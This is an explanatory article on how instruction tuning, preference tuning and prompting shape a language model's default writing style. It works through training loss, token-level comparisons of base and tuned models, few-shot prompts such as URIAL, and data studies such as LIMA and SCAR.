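# How instruction tuning changes the default writing style of language models

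## What are a default style and instruction tuning?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its default style is how it writes when the request doesn't specify a style, such as whether it is terse or wordy and whether it uses paragraphs or bullet points. Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with desired answers. It is a common way to change the default style, for instance toward gender-inclusive wording or away from stock phrases.

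Take the request "Why does bread go stale?" One model might answer like this:

> **Why bread goes stale**
> - **Starch:** After baking, the starch slowly recrystallizes and the crumb turns firm.
> - **Moisture:** Water moves from the crumb to the crust, and then into the air.
>
> Would you like some storage tips?

Another might write:

> Mostly because the starch slowly recrystallizes after baking, which makes the crumb firm. It also dries out.

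The two answers have nearly the same content, and the request called for neither layout. If a model answers hundreds of such questions in the first way, headings and bullets are its default. If the person adds "two sentences, no bullet points" and the model complies, the result is a style on request, which shows only that the model can write that way. Many models can write the second answer when asked but still write the first whenever the request doesn't specify a style.

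Companies write down some of the defaults they want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's public rulebook for its models, describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook itself, gives the example of a user who asks for code without saying whether they want an explanation or just code that runs. Tone and style defaults have the lowest level of authority in the rulebook, so context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the assistant to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly allows swearing. The boundary between default and requested style is therefore a bit blurry, because a request can imply a style without stating it.

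Models can also show their default style when asked to write in another. The grading scheme in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has a category for answers that use the requested style in some parts and revert to the default register in others. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in imitation of human authors, but each model's reviews formed a separate cluster on a map of the texts. Four of the models, including GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2, were further from the human authors on the map than the other two. This difference is less certain than the clusters because the study used t-SNE to make the map, which reduces many measurements to two dimensions and preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances.

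### From pretraining to a deployed model

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. If it is given the question about bread, it may well produce five more questions, as if continuing a quiz. A base model has pretraining habits, which are ways of writing it favours because they are frequent in the text it was trained on. Which habits appear depends on the kind of document it seems to be continuing.

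Instruction tuning comes next. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests and good answers, with markers that show whose turn it is. The model learns what kind of text follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, including the style of the training answers.

Preference tuning usually comes next. The training data are judgments that one answer is better than another, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, either through reinforcement learning or through a direct method such as DPO (direct preference optimization). If the judges prefer answers with bullet points, the model gradually uses more of them.

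A system prompt acts after all of this. It is a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation, and it changes no weights: take it away and its effect goes too. The same holds for few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt. (OpenAI reserves the name "system" for its own messages and calls an application builder's messages "developer" messages. Both are system prompts in the sense used here.)

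The evidence conflicts on which training stage produces the familiar machine style. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, in which models received 500 words of human text and wrote the next 500. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("..., making the crumb firm") two to five times as often as people did, and base versions of Llama imitated human text better than the tuned versions. The experiment measures how much of a habit remains when the prompt supplies a style to match.

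Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, sampled free-standing answers on diverse topics, which comes closer to measuring defaults. Across four pairs of base and tuned models, Mahapatra found no statistically significant difference in how far 24 stylistic features differed from human rates, and concluded that alignment training doesn't create the "AI voice". The numbers don't really support that conclusion. In three of the four pairs the average overuse rose with tuning, and in the OLMo-1B pair it rose from about 8 times the human rate to about 105 times. Most of that last average comes from headings, which the tuned model used at some 2,100 times the human rate. A test on averages can easily miss a real change when one feature can outweigh the other 23, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that tuning has no effect.

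### The training loss

Training adjusts the model's weights so as to reduce a number called the loss. Write the tokens of the request as $I_1,\dots,I_m$ and the tokens of the desired answer as $C_1,\dots,C_n$. The usual loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(C_j \mid I_1,\dots,I_m,\,C_1,\dots,C_{j-1})$$

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token of the desired answer, given the request and the answer's earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The largest penalties therefore fall where the desired answer departs from what the model would have written, including at choice points, where a style norm and a pretraining habit lead to different next tokens. The formula does not separate style from content, so a bullet and a fact both count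 toward the same sum.

The sum covers only the answer. The model receives the request as input but is not scored on predicting it, which practitioners call masking the request. The models in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) were trained this way, as was the Polish model in the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025). The obvious argument for masking is that an assistant never has to write the user's half of the conversation.

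In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) scored the request as well as the answer, and found that this helps when requests are long and answers short, or when there are few examples. With one set of 13,533 such pairs, the tuned Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a second model compares the answers with those of an older system. With LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen pairs, the win rate barely changed (33.1% against 32.9%). They attribute the gain to less overfitting, since models that learned from the answers alone produced text more similar to the training answers.

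Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave request tokens and answer tokens separate weights in the training loss, each between 0 and 1. They trained 525 models, covering five base models and three datasets. The conventional setting (0 for the request, 1 for the answer) never had the best average score, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. This is weaker evidence against the conventional setting than it seems, because the best setting was picked from about 35 using the same benchmarks. Scoring the request also did better in a controlled comparison in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), but only by 39.4 to 38.7.

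All of these experiments measured general ability rather than default style. If scoring the request makes a model's output less like the training answers, it may improve results on reasoning benchmarks but make it harder to teach a house style, which depends largely on resembling those answers. In practice, software defaults often determine which parts are scored. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training tool, lists answer-only scoring as the default when the dataset separates request from answer, and full-sequence scoring otherwise. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, scored both parts because that was the same tool's default at the time.

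Many tuning experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices for each weight matrix it adapts. The model adds the product of the pair to the original matrix. For a square matrix 4,096 numbers wide, a rank-8 LoRA pair has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million numbers in the original matrix.

### What a style norm can demand

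A style norm is a stated rule about the wording or layout of answers rather than their content. Some style norms affect many more decisions than others.

Whether a model follows layout norms, which govern lists and headings, often depends on a few early decisions. Mahapatra argues that a heading or a list item narrows what can plausibly come next, so a model that has started a structured format tends to stay in it. If that's right, a model following a norm against lists mainly has to avoid starting one. Norms about single words or punctuation marks ("don't write *delve*", "no em dashes") apply to choices throughout the answer, and following such a norm once does little to ensure that the model follows it the next time.

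Some norms affect grammar. In Polish, "the new teacher came" is *nowy nauczyciel przyszedł* for a man and *nowa nauczycielka przyszła* for a woman. The adjective, noun and verb all change, so a model that replaces only the noun writes an ungrammatical sentence.

Register, or voice, is the most diffuse aspect of style. An instruction like "write plainly" or "sound like a colleague" doesn't refer to any particular token. Linguists measure register through the joint frequencies of many small features, and *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses 67 of them to compare model text with human text.

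Norms also differ in whether they require or forbid something. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) pairs a norm that requires using a given keyword at least twice with an opposing norm that forbids using it. A program checks the answers by counting the keyword, so an answer that uses it exactly once satisfies neither norm.

A ban is harder to follow than a request to include something. A model has to use a requested keyword in only two places, say, but a ban applies at every token. If a model has an independent 0.2% chance of producing a forbidden dash at each token, it has only about a 37% chance of writing a 500-token answer without one. A ban is also harder to teach by example, because a good answer contains the things a norm requires but doesn't mark where a forbidden dash would have gone. Preference tuning has an advantage here, since the rejected answer can contain the fault.

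### Measuring compliance

The simplest measure is how often a feature occurs, relative to human text. Mahapatra counts a feature's uses per 1,000 words in the model's output, does the same for a human corpus, and divides:

$$\text{amplification ratio} = \frac{\text{uses per 1,000 words of model text}}{\text{uses per 1,000 words of human text}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model uses a feature as often as people do. Averaged over 13 models, headings appeared at about 169 times the human rate and semicolons at about 3% of it.

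The size of the difference depends on which human texts are used for comparison. Mahapatra's baseline mixes all sorts of documents, while people mostly ask assistants for explanations, which have more headings than novels do. Part of the 169 therefore comes from genre, as Mahapatra acknowledges. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* reduces this problem by treating conversation, research papers, how-to articles, stories and news separately. Human writing also varies from one text to another, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales a model's stylistic shift by the ordinary variation between one chunk of a human text and the next. Raw counts don't adjust for genre or for this variation. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in a large body of model text and 870 times in the human one, which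 is suggestive, but it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from subject matter.

Where a norm calls for specific corrections, researchers can compare the model's output with a text that an expert has corrected. Suppose the expert changed 10 words and the model changed 8, 6 of them correctly. Precision is the share of the model's changes that were right, here 6/8, or 75%. Recall is the share of the needed changes that the model made, here 6/10, or 60%. Accuracy, the share of all words that are right, would be misleading because a model that changes nothing in a 1,000-word text with 10 words to fix scores 99%, even though its recall is zero.

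Measuring register usually requires a judge, either a person or another model. Under the rubric in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the judge scores the dominant register, so a response can still be a full match if one sentence departs from it. Judges can assess things no program can count, but a judging model has its own stylistic habits and may be lenient toward them. The choice of measure can also change what the results seem to support. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best weight on answer tokens averaged 0.43 on a benchmark that a program checks and 0.64 on AlpacaEval, which a model judges.

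Whether these measures capture a default or a style on request depends on the prompts. To show that tuning has changed a default, a researcher has to compare the model's answers before and after tuning, with a system prompt and request that neither mention the norm nor hint at it. Even a question laid out in bullet points can lead the model to answer in bullet points. In their study of gender-inclusive Polish, Wróblewska and Żuk explicitly ask the model for an inclusive version of a text, so their scores measure style on request. Defaults are harder to measure in commercial models. OpenAI may insert system messages that developers using its models cannot see, so an outsider who sends a neutral request may be measuring the trained default plus a hidden instruction.

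## What does tuning change in the model's predictions?

At every position in an answer, a model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Tuning changes the logits, and to change a default style, it has to change which token has the highest one at the choice points.

### One choice point

Suppose a company wants answers in plain prose, and its model is about to start answering the question about stale bread. To keep things simple, assume that only two tokens are possible: "Mostly", which fits the norm, and the pair of asterisks that opens a bold heading, which is the habit. If their logits are $a$ and $b$, the probability of "Mostly" is

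$$p = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Only the difference $a-b$ matters. It equals the log-odds of "Mostly", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The training loss at this position is $-\log p$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = p-1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = 1-p$$

Training raises $a$ and lowers $b$, because both changes reduce the loss. The derivative for each logit has a magnitude of 0.99 when "Mostly" has a probability of 1%, 0.5 when the two tokens are equally likely, and 0.01 when "Mostly" reaches 99%. With a full vocabulary, the derivative for the desired token is still its probability minus one. The derivative for every other token is that token's own probability, so the downward pressure is greatest on the most probable alternatives.

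A probability of 1% corresponds to log-odds of about −4.6, and 99% to about +4.6. Raising the probability of "Mostly" from 1% to 99% therefore takes a log-odds shift of about 9.2, compared with about 4.6 if it starts at 50%.

A strong habit costs much less extra training than these numbers suggest. If training adjusted the two logits directly, in small steps with a constant learning rate, getting from 1% to 50% would take only about 5% of the steps needed to reach 99%, because the push is strongest while the model is badly wrong. About three quarters of the steps would go on the stretch from 95% to 99%. (Real training adjusts weights that all positions share, so the timing will differ. The sharing is also what lets a model apply a norm to requests that weren't in the training data.)

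### From one choice to a whole answer

Raising an already high probability of compliance matters because an answer involves many choices. With 20 independent choices, a model that complies at each with probability 95% writes a fully compliant answer only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of the time. At 99% per choice it does so about 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 98%.

Real choices aren't independent, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. One bold heading makes another more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a rough formula for this kind of contagion in reasoning errors. If $\bar q$ is the failure rate when all earlier steps were right and $c$ is the strength of the contagion, the failure rate at step $t$ is roughly

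$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

The formula is an intuition that nobody has fitted to data, but it shows how misleading an average failure rate can be. With $\bar q = 1\%$ and $c = 0.1$, the failure rate climbs to about 6% by the twentieth choice and averages 2.9%. Someone who measured that average and assumed independence would expect 56% of answers to comply fully. Under the formula, 82% do, because the failure rate stays at 1% until the first failure. In the extreme case, where each answer is either wholly in the new style or wholly in the old one, 95% compliance per choice means that 95% of answers comply fully, whereas independence would give 36%.

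Choice points also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the argument that long outputs must fail because small error rates compound. The paper proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, with error rate $e_{\text{key}}$, and the rest have a much lower rate $e_{\text{non}}$. For a given average error rate, unequal rates make a flawless answer slightly less likely. The formula is encouraging for long answers only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer does. That's plausible for a norm against lists but much less so for a norm against dashes.

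Experimental evidence suggests that small choices can redirect a whole answer, though this evidence comes from mathematics. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose reasoning had improved through reinforcement learning. As it wrote, they replaced some of its tokens with the base model's choices. About 29 replacements per answer were enough to cut its accuracy on a set of competition problems from about 25% to about 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable in context.

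### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, where "alignment" covers both instruction tuning and preference tuning. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which previously learned formats to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a model, and they tested this with 1,000.

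If the hypothesis is right, a model's default style should be easy to change when the desired style is common in the pretraining text. The web is full of short, plain explanations, so it should take little to get a model that opens with headings to write that way instead. A style that is rare in the pretraining text should be harder to get, because the model has learned little of it for tuning to select.

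The hypothesis is also vague, since it doesn't define "knowledge" or "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated it in terms of program length. They asked how short a program with access to a pretrained model can be and still reach a given score on a task. Any training examples, added weights or prompt in the program count toward its length. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that short programs are enough for many tasks that would require very long ones without the model. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Unaided, none of the three base models they tested exceeded 29.6%.

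The closest test to a style norm was IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether the model followed each instruction. Reaching the best scores took a little over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining text. But IFEval measures whether models follow explicit instructions, so we can't infer from this result how much information it takes to change a default.

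### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how tuning changes a model's predictions. They gave a tuned model a request and generated its answer by always taking the most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and recorded how the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

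Across 1,000 requests comparing the base model Llama-2-7B with its tuned chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. At 7.8%, a 250-token answer contains about 20 shifted positions. The shifted share was similarly low for Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were tuned only on examples.

The tokens at those positions were mostly stylistic. They included "Thank" and "Hello" at the start of answers, "Here" and "1" where a list begins, "However", the beginnings of apologies and refusals, and the first piece of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. Factual words were usually unshifted. For example, when the key fact in an answer was "Chihuahua", the base model also ranked that word first.

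Tuning changed the model's predictions mostly near the beginning of an answer. After about the fifth token, the token the tuned model chose ranked, on average, among the base model's top five. By the end of an answer, the base model often gave the tuned model's choice a probability close to 1.

These requests mostly didn't specify a style, so the comparison nearly measures a difference in defaults. But the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had begun, and an opening like "Thank you for asking!" strongly hints at what should follow. An unshifted position therefore shows only that the base model would continue the style, not that it would have written that way unprompted. This probably also explains some of the fading, since the hint gets stronger with every token.

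Ranks also don't show the size of a shift. A token in second place might have a probability of 45% or 2%, and reaching 99% takes a much larger change in log-odds from 2% than from 45%.

Later work suggests that how much predictions shift depends heavily on the kind of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models that were already instruction-tuned and then received further training on reasoning problems. After training on worked solutions, 78.9% of positions were unshifted, 15.6% marginal and 5.5% shifted. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, the figures were 95.1%, 4.8% and 0.2%. The words that shifted after training on solutions included "requested", "allowed" and "sequence", which are part of the training problems' phrasing, while those that shifted after reinforcement learning included "count" and "sum". Imitation picks up the wording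 of its examples along with their content, which is a side effect when training for reasoning but the purpose when training for a house style.

Meng and colleagues found the same contrast with a measure that compares whole probability distributions instead of ranks. Reinforcement learning left at least 83% of positions almost unchanged. Training on examples changed many more positions, and the differences stayed elevated throughout the answer, so early shifts don't always fade.

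Where reinforcement learning changed the distribution substantially, the token that became most likely had already been among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. With the less restrictive training method, the base model had given only about 5% of these tokens a probability below 1%. This is to be expected, because reinforcement learning rewards answers the model has produced, and a token with a probability of 1% rarely turns up to be rewarded. Training on examples supplies the token every time. The full shift of 9.2 in log-odds may therefore be easier to get from examples, although the experiments did not use rewards for style.

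### Three examples in place of tuning

If a base model can continue in an assistant's style, a prompt may be able to start it in that style. Lin and colleagues built such a prompt, called URIAL, from a system prompt and three fixed examples, 1,011 tokens in all. The example answers imitate a commercial assistant. They open in a friendly way and, where it suits the question, continue with a numbered list and end with a short summary. One answer declines a request for help torturing a friend who stole money, and offers advice instead.

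Other language models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its tuned version. The base version of Llama-2-70B also scored higher than its tuned version, 4.74 to 4.67, but the base version of the smaller Llama-2-7B scored lower, 4.33 to 4.47. The style of the examples seems to account for a good part of the effect. When Llama-2-7B received examples written in a plain, basic style and no system prompt, it averaged only 3.18.

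Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* and got less favourable results. They used MT-Bench, where a judge model scores two-turn conversations out of 10. The tuned version had the higher average in every pair, and the gap was usually wider on the second turn. Llama-3-8B with URIAL scored 6.84 on the first turn and 4.65 on the second, while its tuned version scored 8.29 and 7.42. URIAL's three examples were all single exchanges, which may explain part of the drop. With two-turn examples instead, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

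They also found that some of URIAL's apparent success came from how the models chose their tokens. URIAL's settings always take the top-scoring token and penalize repetition. With these settings, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with them. The tuned model did well under a wide range of settings. This fits the arithmetic above, because a base model may rank a suitable token first but leave a lot of probability on other tokens, so random sampling often picks one of those. Tuning moves that probability onto the preferred token.

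To separate the style of the examples from their content, they paired each example question with an answer to a different question. Mistral scored 6.24 when the answers came from the same category of task, and so had roughly the right style but the wrong content. It scored 4.13 when they came from a different category, and so had the wrong style too. Style clearly matters, but even the higher score was slightly below Mistral's score with no examples.

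Neither study counted stylistic features. The scores are a judge model's ratings of the general quality of responses whose style came from a prompt, so they don't show that a prompt can replace a tuned default. The weak second turns give reason to doubt that it can, because a default has to last for a whole conversation.

### Changing only the output layer

The token comparison shows where predictions change but not how deep in the network the change begins. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the shallow part. A language model's layers process the text into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final matrix converts the hidden state into logits. They froze all the base model's layers and trained only a correction to the final matrix:

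$$\text{logits} = (W_b + \Delta W)\,f_b(x)$$

Here $f_b(x)$ is the base model's hidden state for the text so far, $W_b$ is its final matrix and $\Delta W$ is the correction. They trained the correction to reproduce the tuned model's next-token probabilities. Since the hidden state stays the same, the correction can't add to what the base model has computed about the text. It can only change which tokens that state makes likely. They call whatever the correction captures "superficial knowledge".

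They then measured how much of the improvement from tuning the correction could recover. Calculated from their scores, the shares are:

| Base model | Maths problems | Avoiding toxic text | Refusing harmful requests | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Llama-2-13B | 62% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 100% | 93% | 74% |
| Qwen-3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

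The correction recovered almost all of the change in safety behaviour, most of the change in truthfulness, and between a quarter and three fifths of the improvement in mathematics. It also brought predictions for roughly the first ten tokens very close to the tuned model's, but left a larger gap later in the answers.

In their examples, the corrected model picks up the tuned model's style but not its accuracy on details. One question asks for the total cost of some pastries. The base model writes a heading and adds up the wrong numbers. The corrected model begins "To find the total cost", as the tuned model does, and works out the three subtotals correctly, but then adds 204, 160 and 330 and gets 894 instead of 694. In another problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The corrected model lays out its reasoning neatly but leaves out "three times a week" and answers 180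 metres instead of 540.

The examples also show that style and content are hard to separate. Much of the correction's gain in mathematics seems to come from working step by step, which both structures the answer and helps the model get it right. A norm of giving only the result could well make a model less accurate.

These shares are probably too high, because Chen and colleagues trained the correction on questions from the same four datasets they used for testing. The tests of refusals and truthfulness used only 100 questions each. The correction is also large. For Llama-2-7B, the final matrix has about 131 million numbers, the same as 2,000 of the rank-8 LoRA pairs described earlier combined.

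In a related criticism, Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single matrix can extract. When they trained only the output layer of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the resulting programs were longer and the scores lower than with other ways of adapting it. Their criticism seems right. Reproducing a change in the output layer can show that the change is shallow, but failing to reproduce it there doesn't show that tuning taught the model something new.

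Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes a change that begins earlier in the network. Laubrock asked base and tuned models whether German texts were written by humans or by AI. The models' internal states contained information that distinguished the two, but their answers used it poorly, and tuning made the answers worse on average. To locate the change, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one training checkpoint to the upper layers of another. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change arose during training on examples and depended on the early layers. So tuning can leave a model's knowledge largely in place and still alter far more than the last step. However, the experiment tested a judgment about text, and a change in default writing style might occur elsewhere in the network.

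### Which style norms need only a few token shifts?

What follows is an inference from the results of these experiments, since none of them tuned a model on a stated style norm and then traced the change token by token.

Norms about openings and layout look like the easiest to follow. "Don't greet the user", "don't praise the question" and "don't use headings" all apply to a few frequent tokens, mostly near the start of an answer, where tuning already shifts predictions most. Once the first sentence is plain prose, the model is more likely to continue that way. A norm against closing offers such as "Would you like some storage tips?" also involves few predictions, chiefly whether to stop or write another sentence.

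A ban on a word or punctuation mark involves few distinct tokens but many positions. It can still be a shallow change if the token is unwanted everywhere. Lowering a rare token's logit by 4.6 makes it about 100 times less likely. If a dash has a 0.2% chance at each token, only 37% of 500-token answers contain no dashes. Lowering its logit by 4.6 reduces that chance to about 0.002%, and about 99% of answers then contain no dashes.

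Tuning is harder when the same token is right in one context and wrong in another. Meng and colleagues found that "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions that training had changed a lot, even though training had barely changed most occurrences of "the". Gender-inclusive Polish often presents this problem. *Nauczyciel* is the correct word for a particular male teacher, but an inclusive norm may rule it out for a teacher of unknown gender, so lowering its score everywhere would introduce errors. The right score depends on who the word refers to. If the base model's hidden state already distinguishes these cases, changing how the model uses that state may be enough. Otherwise, tuning has to change the hidden state itself. If the new form is common, the grammar learned in pretraining may then be enough to make the adjective and verb agree with it, but pretraining helps less with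 forms that are rare in the text.

Register is the hardest part of style to change with a few token shifts, because it is spread over many small features. A model could move a long way toward plain writing through small changes in probability at thousands of positions, while the top-ranked token stayed the same at most of them. A count of shifted tokens would then miss most of the change. Brevity also requires planning. To explain in two sentences why bread goes stale, a model has to choose the one or two facts worth giving before it writes either sentence, and a list of favoured tokens doesn't identify those facts.

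## How many examples does it take, and of what kind?

A hundred to a few thousand examples often seem to be enough to set layout and general tone, provided the answers share one style and the requests vary. This estimate comes mostly from experiments that scored the overall quality of answers, or their layout on a single task. There is less evidence about specific style norms.

### A thousand consistent answers

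LIMA is the best-known case for small datasets. Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They wanted the requests to vary but the answers to read as if a single assistant had written them.

The researchers took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. Much of the work was making the borrowed answers fit the intended style. They filtered out Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or mentioned other answers. In the wikiHow articles, they replaced the opening "This article" with "The following answer". The answers they wrote themselves usually acknowledged the question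 before answering it.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new requests. They preferred LIMA's answer, or saw no significant difference, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. These figures measure which answers people preferred, and nobody counted stylistic features.

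To find out what made the data effective, Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller model on various sets of 2,000 examples and had GPT-3.5 grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange training data raised the average grade by about half a point. The filtered Stack Exchange data also beat wikiHow data, which had good answers but only "how to" questions. Increasing the amount of filtered data up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

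This is weak evidence about style in general, because the grading instructions reserved the top grade for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model that had learned to write excellent plain prose couldn't have earned it. The filters also selected for both quality and style, so it's unclear how much of the half point came from style.

Adding a few training examples sometimes had a large effect. Six examples with layout requirements, such as a product page with named sections, greatly improved the model's answers to other requests that specified a structure, including one for a marketing plan, which no training example contained. This result concerns the model's ability to follow a requested style rather than its default style, and it rests on a handful of test questions. Adding 30 conversations raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45% to 76%.

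### What levels off after 100 examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether so little data is also enough for reasoning. They tuned base models on growing numbers of examples and found that accuracy $P$ on each task roughly followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a fitted constant. Accuracy kept improving, with diminishing returns, up to the largest number of examples they tested.

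They then examined the mistakes Llama-3 models made on school mathematics and on questions that require combining two facts. The training answers had a fixed layout of one or more smaller questions, each followed by its answer, and then the final answer after a delimiter. They used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Format errors fell with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 mathematics examples and 2,700 fact questions.

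So layout and reasoning can improve at very different rates, even though the model learns both from the same loss. This is likely because the layout is the same in every example, while each problem needs different reasoning. The mathematics prompts didn't ask for the layout, so it had become a default in a narrow sense. But the test questions closely resembled the training questions, and the model might well have used another layout for a request unrelated to mathematics.

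The 100-example figure also applies only to a simple template. Tone and word choice may need more examples. The template itself may have needed fewer, since the comparison tested no number between 0 and 100. The format check, which used GPT-4o, covered only wrong answers, so it would have missed any format errors in correct ones.

Another of their experiments shows how misleading preference judgments can be. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. On the fact questions GPT-4o preferred the specialized copy, so judges don't always favour a chatty style, but style may explain much of LIMA's success with them.

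Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis is an oversimplification. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this criticism relies on the hypothesis's undefined terms, because it assumes that a model that already has an ability should reach its best performance very quickly.

### Why the answers should agree with each other

A simple calculation shows what inconsistent examples do. Suppose that a share $q$ of the training answers follow a norm at some choice point, and that nothing in the requests indicates which ones. If the model follows the norm with probability $p$, its average loss there is

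$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Training loss is lowest when the model follows a style rule as often as its training examples do. If 90% of the examples comply, the best-fitting model complies 90% of the time, and more data of the same kind won't change that. If an answer involves 20 independent choices, each with a 90% chance of complying, only about 12% of answers would comply fully.

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, studied the effect of consistency on general performance. They divide the style of an answer into two components. Linguistic form covers presentation, including sentence structure, punctuation, layout and words like "however". Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content is, given the request. If someone asks for a sorting algorithm, merge sort is a predictable answer and the notoriously slow Stooge sort is a surprising one. One way to measure surprisal is perplexity,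 which is the exponential of the average loss per answer token. (Surprisal is about what an answer contains, so a style norm in the sense used here would cover only linguistic form.)

To separate the components, they prepared three answers to each request: a human answer, a chat model's rewrite of the human answer, and the chat model's own answer. Rewriting makes the form more uniform but keeps the human content. The chat model's own answers are more uniform in both respects. They tuned CodeLlama-7B on the programming answers and Llama-3-8B on answers to LIMA's requests. With GPT-3.5 as the chat model, the results were:

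| Training answers | Programming problems solved on the first try | Win rate against GPT-4 on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.6% | 1.9% |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5's own | 31.0% | 5.7% |

GPT-4 had rated the three sets of answers as similar in quality. The win rates could reflect the preferences of the judge, which was itself a chat model. The programming results are harder to dismiss because each generated program either passes its tests or fails. But machine answers differ from human ones in more than consistency, and those other differences may explain part of the gain. Consistency also doesn't make up for errors. Programming answers from the weaker Llama-2-13B were consistent too, but they were rated much lower for correctness, and training on them was no better than training on human answers.

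Li and colleagues then trained a small network to give each answer a score $R$, and used it to pick examples from larger datasets. For any request, the chat model's own answer should score higher than the rewrite, and the rewrite higher than the human answer. If answer $a$ should outrank answer $b$, the loss for the pair is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \alpha-R(a)+R(b)\bigr)$$

which is zero once $a$ leads by the margin $\alpha$. A pair counts only if both answers pass a quality threshold, so that the network doesn't learn to reward uniform but bad answers.

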